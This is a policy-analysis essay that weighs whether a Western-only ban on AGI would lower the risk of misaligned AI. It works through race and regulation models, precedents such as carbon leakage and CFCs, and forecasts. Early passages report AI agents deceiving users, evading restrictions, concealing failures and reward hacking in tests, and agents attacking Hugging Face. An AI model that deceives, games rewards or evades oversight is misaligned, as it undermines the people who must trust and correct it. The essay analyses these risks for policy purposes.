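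The Western companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute adds that some of them now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

### What the grades leave unknown

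These assessments cover documents, procedures and tests of today's models, so they are very weak evidence about whether a future AGI would be misaligned. Nobody knows how much a better safety framework lowers the chance that an AGI escapes control, so nobody can convert the gap between a C+ and a D- into values for m_W and m_F. The graders gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety and called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". OpenAI had the index's highest score for risk assessment in the same month that its agents attacked Hugging Face.

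Tests don't show a clear difference between Chinese and American models. The Indian Express cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI agents deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures in tests, echoing concerns about American systems. One likely reason is that developers in both countries train agents by reinforcement learning, so agents from both learn reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task as intended. According to Colville, Alibaba researchers concluded in June that reward hacking is inevitable when a model is trained hard towards an imperfect objective.

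Measuring cheating directly would be more informative than grading paperwork. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) announces a benchmark of how often models cheat on various tasks. But a model that never cheated on the benchmark might still behave differently once it was far more capable or could recognise a test.

If a developer's care matters as much as Amodei thinks, the developers that look hardest for warning signs have an advantage in keeping control of AGI. Published evidence suggests these are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the same developers a Western restriction would stop.

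### How competition makes builders less careful

A developer's care also depends on how much it fears losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which teams trade safety for speed. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI causes a disaster with probability 0.3 and otherwise works.

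A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters. If µ is low, a team can easily overtake a more skilful one by taking fewer safety precautions.

Suppose two teams are racing, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Each extra win is worth about 0.8, the chance that the winning AI works, so the team gains 0.008. But it would have won half the races anyway, and in those its AI is now 0.01 less likely to work, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut. The other team does the same, and both keep cutting until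 they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team still wins half the time.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives

safety level = µ / (n·e)

up to a maximum of 1. The results change if the teams know more. When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can afford to be careful and weak ones gamble. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety level is its lead divided by e, again up to 1. The table shows the chance of disaster that follows from the paper's formulas.

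| Teams | Hostility (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by gambling. But more teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to need to gamble.

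More surprisingly, the race is safest in every row when the teams know nothing, so public leaderboards could make a real race more dangerous by showing companies how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes trust and agreements harder.

### When regulation helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when rules would improve on what competing teams choose. In their model, a team that ignores safety works v times as fast as a safe team, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses all its gains. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has done best. The result below applies when the final prize is close and worth much more than the income earned before reaching it.

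If all teams are unsafe, they reach the prize v times sooner, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Universal safety is therefore better when v(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/v

Individual teams need a stronger reason to be safe. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total, before counting its speed and its risk. Safety therefore spreads by itself only when 3v(1 − p) is less than 1. Regulation helps between the two limits:

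1 − 1/v < p < 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, this range runs from 33 to 78 percent. Above it, fear of a setback is enough to make two teams behave safely. Below it, faster progress is worth the risk in this model, so a safety rule does more harm than good. With more than two teams, the upper limit rises because at least one is more likely to skip precautions and win. If the prize is a long way off, most teams behave safely anyway, and in the model it is sometimes better to encourage them to take more risk.

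In the model, a 20 percent risk justifies regulation only if cutting corners makes a team less than 1.25 times as fast. That result is not a reason for governments to ignore a 20 percent chance of a misaligned AGI. A setback in the model only deprives the racers of their winnings, whereas a misaligned AGI would also harm billions of people who were never in the race. Counting that harm would lower the level of risk at which regulation starts to help.

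### What changes when one side withdraws

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that all teams stay in the race, are equally hostile to one another and have the same range of possible capabilities. None of these assumptions holds after a Western ban. In the model, if one of two teams leaves, the other has nobody to beat, so it chooses full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

No real builder would be that safe. The model assumes that full precautions always work, and nobody yet knows what full precautions for an AGI would be. A Chinese company would also still have Chinese rivals. If three of six equal teams withdrew, and the remaining teams knew nothing about their capabilities, the risk in the model would fall from 83 to 67 percent (with µ and e equal to 1).

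The teams in the model also know the danger and weigh it correctly. A real developer that doesn't believe it could lose control of its AGI will take the same risks whether or not it has rivals. A ban that might end changes the incentives too, because a follower that expects American companies to return in two years has a reason to finish before then.

Han and colleagues' payoffs can be extended to a follower whose rival has accepted safety rules. With v at 1.5, the follower gains by cutting corners whenever p is below 67 percent, because a slow and careful rival is easy to beat. If the rival has left the race entirely, the follower gains by cutting corners only when p is below 33 percent. In this model, a full ban therefore gives the follower more reason to be careful than ordinary safety rules do.

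Pacing could have the opposite effect. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. A restriction that halved the lead would therefore halve the leader's safety level, unless the law set a minimum. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that earlier research had not adequately studied how a state's relative position affects the risks it takes.

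### What a delay is worth

A later AGI gives safety researchers more time, and an illustrative rule for the value of that time is

m(d) = m0·2^(−d/H)

Here m0 is the chance of losing control without a delay, d is the delay in years, and H is the number of years of safety work that halves the risk. If m0 is 0.2, H is 5 and d is 2, the risk falls to about 0.15. In the full-ban example, this lower risk would raise the counterfactual reduction from 37 percent to just over 50 percent.

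The timelines calculated earlier imply larger differences. If the West stopped now, AGI would come 4.4 years later than without a restriction, lowering the risk to 0.11. If it stopped just before AGI, the delay would be 2.3 years and the risk would be 0.15.

A delay can also make up for a less careful builder. With H at 5, five years of extra safety work offset a builder twice as likely to lose control, and about three years offset one 1.5 times as likely. In the full-ban example, suppose followers are 1.5 times as likely as the West to lose control, with or without the ban. The ban then removes only 12 percent of the risk if the delay adds no useful safety work, and 33 percent if it adds two useful years.

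Nobody has measured H. At H = 2, a two-year delay halves the risk to 0.10, but at H = 20 the same delay lowers the risk only to 0.19. The rule also assumes that the risk halves at a steady rate, although researchers might make no progress for years and then solve the main problem, or find that no solution exists.

### Whether safety research would continue

The delay in the formula counts only years in which safety research continues at its normal speed. If a ban halved that speed, researchers would need four years to do two years' work.

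A ban on training new models would probably slow safety research somewhat, because much of it uses frontier models. Researchers try to find out what these models compute internally and whether they behave differently when they detect a test. They could probably keep learning from existing models for a while, but researchers in 2035 might find the models of 2026 as uninformative as Amodei found those of 2023.

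For example, research might run at full speed for the first two years of a ban and at a quarter of that speed afterwards, because researchers would have no new models to study. A ten-year ban would then yield only four years' worth of progress. With m0 at 0.2 and H at 5, the risk would fall to 0.11, compared with 0.05 if research had continued at full speed.

Restrictions could also affect funding for safety research, because the companies that build frontier models do a lot of it. A company barred from training larger models could move researchers and chips into safety work, or it could lose its investors and dismiss the researchers. Western safety research helps only if the follower uses it. Publishing it makes that possible, but a Chinese company in a hurry might ignore methods that made its model slower or less useful.

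Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that a restriction should allow research on real AI systems. Human safety researchers are scarce and slow, so he wants AI systems to do much of the safety research, which requires chips and fairly capable models. A permanent ban on anything dangerous would be simpler to write, but it would restrict the research that the delay was supposed to make possible.

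Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would first use the time to try to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that people at present levels of intelligence can solve the problem. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop them, apply them and then wait for the enhanced people to do the research. Copying a human brain into a computer might eventually be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

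### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith argues that because safety progress takes time, developers who have too little time at each stage to make the next generation of AI safe will eventually build one they can't control. He says that anyone who considers this scenario realistic but opposes all restraint is, in effect, planning for humanity to die if it happens.

He also argues that two countries in this position need not be in a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if a country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the competitor is certain to rush, rushing is the better choice, because 50 percent is less than 60 and the winner also gets the kind of world it prefers. If the competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which may well outweigh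 the value of winning.

Each country therefore wants to do what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If each country expects the other to rush, both will rush, even though each would have preferred to hold back if it had expected the other to do the same.

On these numbers, a country that stops alone raises the risk from 50 to 60 percent if the competitor is certain to finish. That estimate excludes what safety researchers could learn during any delay. With H at 5, stopping would lower the risk if it delayed the competitor's system by more than about 16 months of useful research.

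Carlsmith distinguishes between using up a lead and dropping out of the race. A country that drops out can still reduce the pressure on others and publish safety research, but whoever stays in the race remains dangerous. He therefore argues mainly for restraint that binds several countries. He is fairly optimistic about domestic regulation of competing companies, and thinks a large coalition that controlled computing power could probably prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years.

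He pictures developers having to meet a safety standard before each new stage, rather than one long pause after which everyone starts racing again. Regulators would adjust the standard as they learned more, or if unapproved projects were catching up. Two rivals would find this hard to run together, because international inspectors might need to see secret training methods to judge an American model, and Washington would assume that anything they saw would reach Beijing.

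### Hardware that accumulates during a pause

A pause in training doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better methods. If a company's stock of chips doubled every year and it trained nothing new for three years, its next model could use eight times as much computing power as its last. Without the pause, the company would probably have built several models in between and learned from the failures of each.

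*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this hardware overhang grows with the length of the pause. Governments that foresaw the jump might be afraid to end the pause. In the two-year example, an abrupt jump would also cancel the benefit of the delay if it made loss of control about a third more likely.

A government can reduce the problem by raising the limit on computing power in stages, as in Carlsmith's system. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, although customer demand might keep chip production high.

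The objection is even weaker when only the West stops. Chinese companies would keep using their chips as they got them, so their progress would be no more abrupt than before. The unused computing power would accumulate in the West, where it would be dangerous mainly if the ban ended suddenly. That could easily happen under a law that lapsed when China came close to AGI, and American companies would then restart with a huge stock of chips and very little time.

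### A less careful builder

Some people fear that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one will decide the future. TIME gives a Chinese laboratory as an example of the kind they fear.

The institute's grades give this fear some support. But the break-even calculation showed that a careless follower makes a restriction harmful only if the follower is also likely enough to finish in time.

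The objection is strongest against a restriction that gives a less careful developer the lead while delaying AGI by only a few months, because researchers would learn little in that time. It is weaker against a restriction that holds followers back for several years. Carlsmith accepts a related objection, that restraint could give authoritarian governments a lasting advantage even if they kept control of their AI, and criticises some safety advocates for being unwilling to discuss it.

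### The costs of waiting

A safe and very capable AI might cure diseases and help prevent other disasters, so waiting to build it would delay those possible benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in 2026 that, for people alive today, even a perfectly run slowdown is worth at most a few years of delay. As Carlsmith describes the argument, people should wait another year only if doing so lowers their risk of dying from superintelligence by more than their risk of dying from something else that year.

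Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at 0.75 percent a year, based on about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. He uses 0.1 percent a year for the risk to civilisation's survival from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, he says, waiting would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the risk of misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks that is easy to achieve for years, though perhaps not for decades.

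The formula for delay can turn this into a stopping point. Let r be the yearly risk that a safe AGI would remove. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk of losing control has fallen to

m = r / (r + ln 2/H)

The table gives the best delay when the risk starts at 20 percent. Bostrom uses a 2.5 percent yearly risk of death, which Carlsmith considers too high.

| Yearly risk that a safe AGI would remove | Best delay if H is 5 years | Best delay if H is 20 years |
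|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (survival of civilisation) | 24 years | 57 years |
| 0.75% (average person, Carlsmith's figure) | 10 years | 3 years |
| 2.5% (average person, Bostrom's figure) | 2 years | None |

When safety research is slower, each year of waiting achieves less, which is a reason to stop waiting sooner, but the danger also lasts longer. People who care mostly about their own lives should then wait less, and those who care mostly about future generations should wait more.

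The calculation assumes that governments can end a delay at the best moment. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* questions this, citing Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium, which was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. If the law required companies to prove that a system was safe, they might not be able to do so for decades. Carlsmith agrees that such a standard would be a mistake, and wants regulators to keep weighing the benefits of further delay against its drawbacks.

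If the West alone stops developing AGI, its governments don't control how long the delay lasts. A follower can end it by building AGI, even if further safety research would still justify waiting.

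## How the probabilities are estimated

To use the formula, a forecaster has to assign probabilities to what followers would do under a Western ban, which nobody has observed. Earlier restrictions that bound only some countries provide some evidence, as do surveys and forecasting sites. Analysts can also build a model and see how much the result changes when they vary the inputs.

### Carbon leakage

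Economists have studied leakage most thoroughly in climate policy. There the rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home.

Some economists estimate carbon leakage by modelling a carbon price in one part of the world economy and computing where production goes. Others study a real scheme after it has run for some years, comparing trade or investment with what they would have expected without it. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews both kinds of study for schemes in which companies trade a limited number of permits to emit. Across 25 modelling studies, the leakage rate ranged from −8 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27 percent. A negative rate means that emissions abroad fell too, for example because cleaner technology spread.

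The studies of real schemes found no statistically significant effect on international trade. This may be partly because the restriction was weak, as European industries received many of their permits free during most of the years studied. China's pilot schemes did push companies to invest outside the regulated regions, although permits cost only about $5 a tonne. In the United States, power companies in a regional scheme bought more electricity from gas plants just outside it.

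*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated leakage rates from data on manufacturing in many countries. The median was about 3 percent, but the mean was 14 percent because a few industries, such as basic metals, had much higher rates than the rest.

In the full-ban example, the West's raw share of the risk is 84 percent. The ban would reduce the risk by 82 percent if the leakage rate were 3 percent, by 61 percent if it were 27 percent, and by 8 percent if it were 90 percent. The example uses a rate of 56 percent, about twice the mean of the carbon models.

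Leakage is likely to be greater with AGI than with carbon, because a Chinese laboratory that carries on exactly as before may become the first to build AGI if its Western rivals are restricted. A Chinese steelworks adds to carbon leakage only if it increases its emissions.

The causes of carbon leakage are a better guide than its rates. In the modelling studies, covering another 10 percent of the world's emissions lowered the estimated leakage rate by almost 5 percentage points. One study found that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28 to 3 percent if China joined the European Union's efforts. Including countries that export fuel also reduces leakage. When regulated countries burn less, fuel gets cheaper and everyone else burns more.

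Chip production could leak in the same way, because a Western ban would leave chipmakers with unsold capacity. Followers could buy it cheaply unless the countries that make the chips also controlled exports. In the carbon models, border tariffs and subsidies lowered leakage rates by about 9 percentage points but did not eliminate leakage.

### Stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the policy's effect by counting citations to 16 founding papers. It compared American scientists with scientists elsewhere, then made the same comparison for RNA interference, a discovery of similar age and importance that the policy didn't affect. If Americans fell behind only in stem cells, the policy was probably the cause.

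American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American scientists recovered much of the loss from 2004 to 2007. Output at elite universities recovered almost completely, which Furman and colleagues attribute to new sources of money. The number of papers written with foreign partners also fell less.

Some of the work therefore moved into partnerships with laboratories under looser rules, while many of the strongest American groups stayed in the United States and found other funding. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the limits even increased funding worldwide by drawing in state governments, industry and philanthropists. The main estimate can't settle that, because it compares Americans with foreigners and doesn't give the world total.

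These scientists turned to private money, but a ban on AGI would forbid the work whoever paid for it. Frontier laboratories already run on private money. They are also harder to move than a biology laboratory because they need thousands of scarce chips.

The case is more useful for judging how long a partial restriction would work. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to get around a funding rule most often when their field was exciting, other money was available and they disagreed with the reason for the rule. All three conditions could easily hold for a rule that limited only public funding for AI or covered only some kinds of training.

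### Biological weapons

After Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States destroyed its stockpile and kept only defensive research. No American work moved to the Soviet Union, which already had its own secret programme. That programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992.

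Nobody can calculate a leakage rate for this case, because nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done if the Americans had continued. If it would have expanded anyway, leakage was zero and the full Soviet danger remained, as in the several-builder version of the formula.

A government could likewise sign an agreement on AGI and break it for years, although a frontier data centre is harder to hide than a biological laboratory. The comparison is weaker for the basic formula, because biological weapons programmes had no end point to reach first, and a Soviet weapon did not replace an American one as a Chinese AGI might replace a Western one.

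### Aerosol sprays

In 1978 the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in most spray cans, because chemists had found that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers switched to other propellants, some of them cheaper, or to pumps and roll-on sticks, so they had little reason to move production abroad.

Most European countries kept using CFCs in sprays. More importantly, the use of CFCs in refrigerators, foams and industrial cleaning kept growing, both in the United States and abroad, and by the mid-1980s this had cancelled much of the earlier fall in world use. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol set international limits on CFCs. By then American producers supported such limits, partly because they expected tighter rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

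This is the most encouraging precedent for a Western restriction, since one country acted first and most of the world eventually followed. But spray-can makers had cheap substitutes. Weaker AI systems could replace AGI for some customers, but hardly for a government that wanted military superiority. The world could also withstand the nine years between the American ban and the treaty because damage to the ozone layer builds up slowly. A treaty on AGI would come too late if a follower built a misaligned AGI during a similar delay.

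An estimate can depend largely on which such precedents a forecaster uses. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study of whether Washington would lead the first project to build very advanced AI, gave its participants data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 23 percent of past AI developments, 57 percent of technologies with both civilian and military uses, and 78 percent of megaprojects. A forecaster's starting estimate could therefore more than triple depending on which group they thought AGI belonged to.

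### Forecasts of who builds AGI first

Metaculus is a website where people submit forecasts and are scored once the answers are known. In a 2025 copy of its question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), 61 forecasters gave Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, a 34.6 percent chance, OpenAI 21.2 percent and Anthropic 18.2 percent, for a total of 74 percent. The other 26 percent covers all other developers, including Meta and xAI as well as every Chinese developer, so the total for Western companies should be higher than 74 percent.

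The Metaculus forecast is compatible with the West's 84 percent in the full-ban example, but it gives no information about what would happen if the West stopped. To get a minimum for w, a forecaster would also have to multiply the 74 percent by the chance that anyone builds AGI before the horizon.

Forecasts by country are even scarcer. In *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, a small play-money prediction market, traders bet on which country will first have economic growth above 30 percent a year because of AI. They gave the United States a 38 percent chance, China 22 percent and Singapore 6 percent. A country could reach that growth using AI built elsewhere, which may explain Singapore's figure.

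The number of possible followers is also uncertain. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a Council on Foreign Relations survey of more than 350 people in spring 2026. Of those surveyed, 46 percent expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected the ability to spread to dozens. Few chose a middle position, so an average of the answers would describe a future that hardly any respondents expected.

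### Forecasts of a catastrophe

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, and 2 percent if it progressed slowly. The corresponding estimates for 2050 were 5 and 1 percent.

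These are not estimates of m_W or m_F. They include engineered diseases and wars in which people used AI on purpose, and they leave out cases where a misaligned AGI took control without killing so many people. They also don't separate Western builders from others.

In the slow scenario, AI progresses slowly everywhere, perhaps because the technology turned out to be difficult, which would hold back Chinese developers as much as American ones. A Western ban, by contrast, would leave followers free to continue. The fall from 10 to 2 percent, a reduction of 80 percent, therefore gives some idea of how much a worldwide slowdown might reduce the risk, but only if the cause of the slow progress doesn't matter.

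*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred 2023) describes a two-day meeting where about 20 forecasters and AI specialists considered American restrictions more directly. They gave a 90 percent chance that programs built around language models would start to improve themselves if the United States did not restrict how such programs called the models. The chance was 67 percent with that restriction, and 60 percent if the country also banned the publication of powerful models.

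This implies that both rules together would remove a third of the risk of one kind of self-improvement. That isn't the same as a third of the global risk of misaligned AGI, since self-improvement need not end in disaster. The participants also expected limits on compute to increase the number of developers at the frontier, because the leaders could no longer pull away. They put the chance of more than ten such developers in 2030 at 68 percent with limits and 51 percent without. The researchers still thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh any harm from a tighter race.

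Only five or six people answered each question on average, and at least one of their forecasts underestimated followers. They gave open models a 45 percent chance of equalling GPT-4 by 2027, but by April 2026 the open model Kimi K2.6 scored far above the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. This is only weak evidence against the forecasters, because events with a 45 percent chance happen often.

No one seems to have published a forecast of the full reduction in risk compared with a world without Western restrictions. The closest substitutes are scenario calculations such as niplav's and Gan's, which rely on their creators' guesses or on illustrative figures.

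### Why forecasts about a ban are hard to score

Twelve forecasters on Metaculus predicted when AI systems would become able to develop AI software, both if the United States restricted compute before 2026 and if it didn't. Their forecasts were July 2028 with a restriction and April 2027 without one, so they seemed to think a restriction would delay this capability by 15 months.

The United States imposed no such restriction, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast and can score only the second. Metaculus also asked about an AI treaty between the United States and China. Forecasters gave it a 1 percent chance if Washington banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5 percent chance otherwise. Metaculus judged that the condition had been met and annulled the 5 percent forecast. In both cases, nobody could check the difference between the two forecasts, which was the interesting part.

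A forecaster who was right about everything could still give a misleading answer, because governments don't pass bans at random. Suppose AI turns out to be very dangerous in 20 futures out of 100 and fairly safe in the other 80. A frightened Congress passes a ban in half of the dangerous futures and in 5 percent of the safe ones. The ban removes 40 percent of the risk of catastrophe in either case, cutting it from 40 to 24 percent in a dangerous future and from 5 to 3 percent in a safe one.

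Congress passes a ban in 14 futures, and 10 of those are dangerous. The correct forecast is therefore an 18 percent chance of catastrophe with a ban and 9 percent without one. Anyone who mistook this difference for the ban's effect would conclude that the ban doubled the risk.

The workshop's forecasts show that this worry is realistic. Participants put the chance of American limits on compute by 2025 at 30 percent if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and at 10 percent if it didn't.

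A better question would describe two futures that are identical until a close vote in Congress, and ask forecasters to compare what happens next. At most one of the two forecasts could be scored, because only one future can happen. Forecasters can still build a track record on shorter-term questions that get answered, such as how far Chinese models will trail a year after an export rule takes effect. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend asking more questions about how a policy would change the outcome. They also point out that few AGI forecasts have been resolved, which leaves little evidence for judging anyone's accuracy.

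### How wording and the choice of experts change answers

In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines being able to outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year difference is reasonable, because companies may take a long time to use a machine that already exists. But framing a question differently, without changing the definition, can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, which is longer than many of the periods over which a government might judge a ban.

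Whether a forecast comes true can also depend on small details. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median forecast gave a 50 percent chance that this would happen by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the American government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

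Researchers can also misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented early results from the institute's expert panel. One question asked people to predict how the panel would later judge events, and the institute revised its report after readers objected to how it described the answers. Someone who expects 30 percent of a panel to say that progress was rapid may still think rapid progress very unlikely.

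The choice of experts matters at least as much. In the study of the US government's role, six professional forecasters and five specialists in AI policy answered the same question with the same historical data. The forecasters gave an average probability of 28 percent that the government would lead the first project, while the specialists gave 40 percent. Three hours of discussion hardly changed their estimates, and the average 90 percent interval ran from 11 to 61 percent.

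In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 61 percent of people aged 35 to 49 expected frontier AI to stay with a few actors, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 or older. The older group was the largest, so a younger sample could have reversed the headline result. Of those who gave their location, 84 percent lived in North America and 3 percent in East Asia and the Pacific, which is a serious weakness in a survey used to predict what China would do.

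The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* deliberately brought together experts who disagreed, 11 of them sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 concerned about it. A survey of either group alone would have appeared to show a consensus. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions that were mostly answered within about a year.

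Superforecasters have a better forecasting record than AI specialists, but mainly on questions unlike this one. The specialists know more about the technology, though some chose their careers because they already feared it, and others work for companies that profit from it. A forecaster can reasonably give weight to both groups, but averaging their estimates would hide how far apart they are.

### A sensitivity table

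Because the inputs are so uncertain, the table shows how the result changes with them. It assumes a full Western ban and keeps the risk without a restriction at P0 = 0.19. It varies c', the chance that a follower builds the first AGI before the horizon, and m_F', the chance that the follower's AGI is misaligned. Each entry is the counterfactual reduction, 1 − c'·m_F'/0.19. The inputs are illustrative and chosen to cover a wide range.

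| Follower builds the first AGI (c') | m_F' = 0.1 | m_F' = 0.2 | m_F' = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84% | 68% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 5% | −42% |

The top row fits an early ban and a horizon of about five years. In the earlier timeline, China needed 6.2 years to reach AGI after an early stop. The bottom row fits only a horizon of decades or a ban so late that a follower is already close to AGI. The middle row could fit a horizon of about ten years, if China tried to build AGI and it turned out to need much more compute than today's models.

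The left column applies only if followers would be half as likely to lose control as Western companies would have been. That would probably require several years of useful safety research, which followers would also have to apply. The poor safety grades of Chinese companies are weak evidence for the right column.

The worst cell, −42 percent, is most plausible after a late ban, when a follower is close to AGI and safety researchers have gained little time. Over a horizon of decades, a c' of 0.9 would more likely come with a lower m_F', because the extra years would also give safety researchers time. The best cell, 84 percent, is easiest to imagine if Beijing also slowed its own developers.

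The table also holds m_W, the West's own chance of losing control, at 0.2. If m_W were 0.1, P0 would fall to 0.11 and the middle cell would change from 37 to −9 percent. If it were 0.3, P0 would be 0.27 and the middle cell would be 56 percent. The result depends on how dangerous followers are compared with the West, so an estimate of m_F' is little use without one of m_W.

### When the inputs move together

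A forecaster can multiply estimates of c' and m_F' to calculate the reduction if both numbers are certain or vary independently. Estimates of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, lead to a reduction of 37 percent. But both numbers depend on how hard the follower races and how easy AGI is to build. A follower that races hard is more likely to finish in time and less likely to be careful. If AGI is easy to build, the follower is also more likely to finish in time, and safety researchers will have made less progress by then.

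Suppose there are three equally likely futures, which lie along the table's diagonal. In the first, c' is 0.3 and m_F' is 0.1, in the second they are 0.6 and 0.2, and in the third they are 0.9 and 0.3. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.2. But the risks in the three futures are 0.03, 0.12 and 0.27, and their average is 0.14 instead of 0.12. The reduction is therefore 26 percent. In general,

average of c'·m_F' = (average c')·(average m_F') + covariance

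The two inputs tend to be high together, so their covariance is positive, at 0.02. This correlation also makes the ban more likely to raise the global risk. The ban does so in one of the three cases along the table's diagonal, compared with one case in nine if all nine cells were equally likely.

The correlation could run the other way, because a rich state project might be both more likely to succeed and better able to afford safety work than a struggling company. If the three futures lay along the opposite diagonal, the average risk would be 0.10 and the reduction would be 47 percent.

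A forecaster can make the same mistake earlier, when estimating c'. Suppose that in half of all futures AGI is easy, and China would have a 90 percent chance of finishing in time if it tried. In the other half, its chance would be 10 percent. China tries in 90 percent of the easy futures, because success looks close, and in 30 percent of the hard ones. On average, it tries 60 percent of the time and would have a 50 percent chance of success, and multiplying these averages gives a c' of 0.30. The correct value is 0.42, because China tries more often when it is more likely to succeed. With m_F' at 0.2, using the correct value lowers the reduction from 68 to 56 percent.

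Builders' chances of losing control are also likely to rise and fall together. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a writer affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard, argues that when AI systems help to build their successors, misalignment will probably either grow or shrink from one generation to the next, because an exact balance would be an unlikely coincidence. If that is right, the danger may turn out to be very small or very large, and a middling estimate such as 20 percent would describe neither outcome.

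This affects how to average the results. Suppose alignment is easy in half of all futures, where the West loses control 2 percent of the time and careless followers lose it 6 percent of the time. In the other half, alignment is hard and each loses control 38 percent of the time. With w at 0.8, c at 0.15 and c' at 0.6, a full ban raises the risk by 44 percent in an easy future and lowers it by 37 percent in a hard one. Averaging those two percentages makes the ban look slightly harmful.

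An easy future has very little risk to begin with, and the ban raises it from 2.5 to 3.6 percent. In a hard future, the ban lowers the risk from 36 to 23 percent. Averaged over both kinds of future, the risk falls from 19.3 to 13.2 percent, a reduction of 32 percent. A forecaster should therefore describe whole futures, estimate the risk in each with and without the ban, and average those risks before calculating the percentage change.

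### What would be most worth measuring

In the formula, c' and m_F' matter equally. In the middle of the table, if the estimate of either one is 10 percent too low, the true reduction is about 6 or 7 points smaller than estimated. Researchers can learn something about c' now, but they have little hope of measuring m_F' well before somebody builds an AGI, because they can't test one that doesn't exist.

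A good estimate of c' would also show how much m_F' matters. If c' is 0.3, a ban raises the global risk only if followers would lose control more than 63 percent of the time. If c' is 0.9, the threshold falls to 21 percent, just above the figure assumed for the West.

c' depends largely on how fast Chinese developers would advance without new American models to learn from. The average Chinese lag is a poor test of this because the measures against distillation and the limits on rented chips came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

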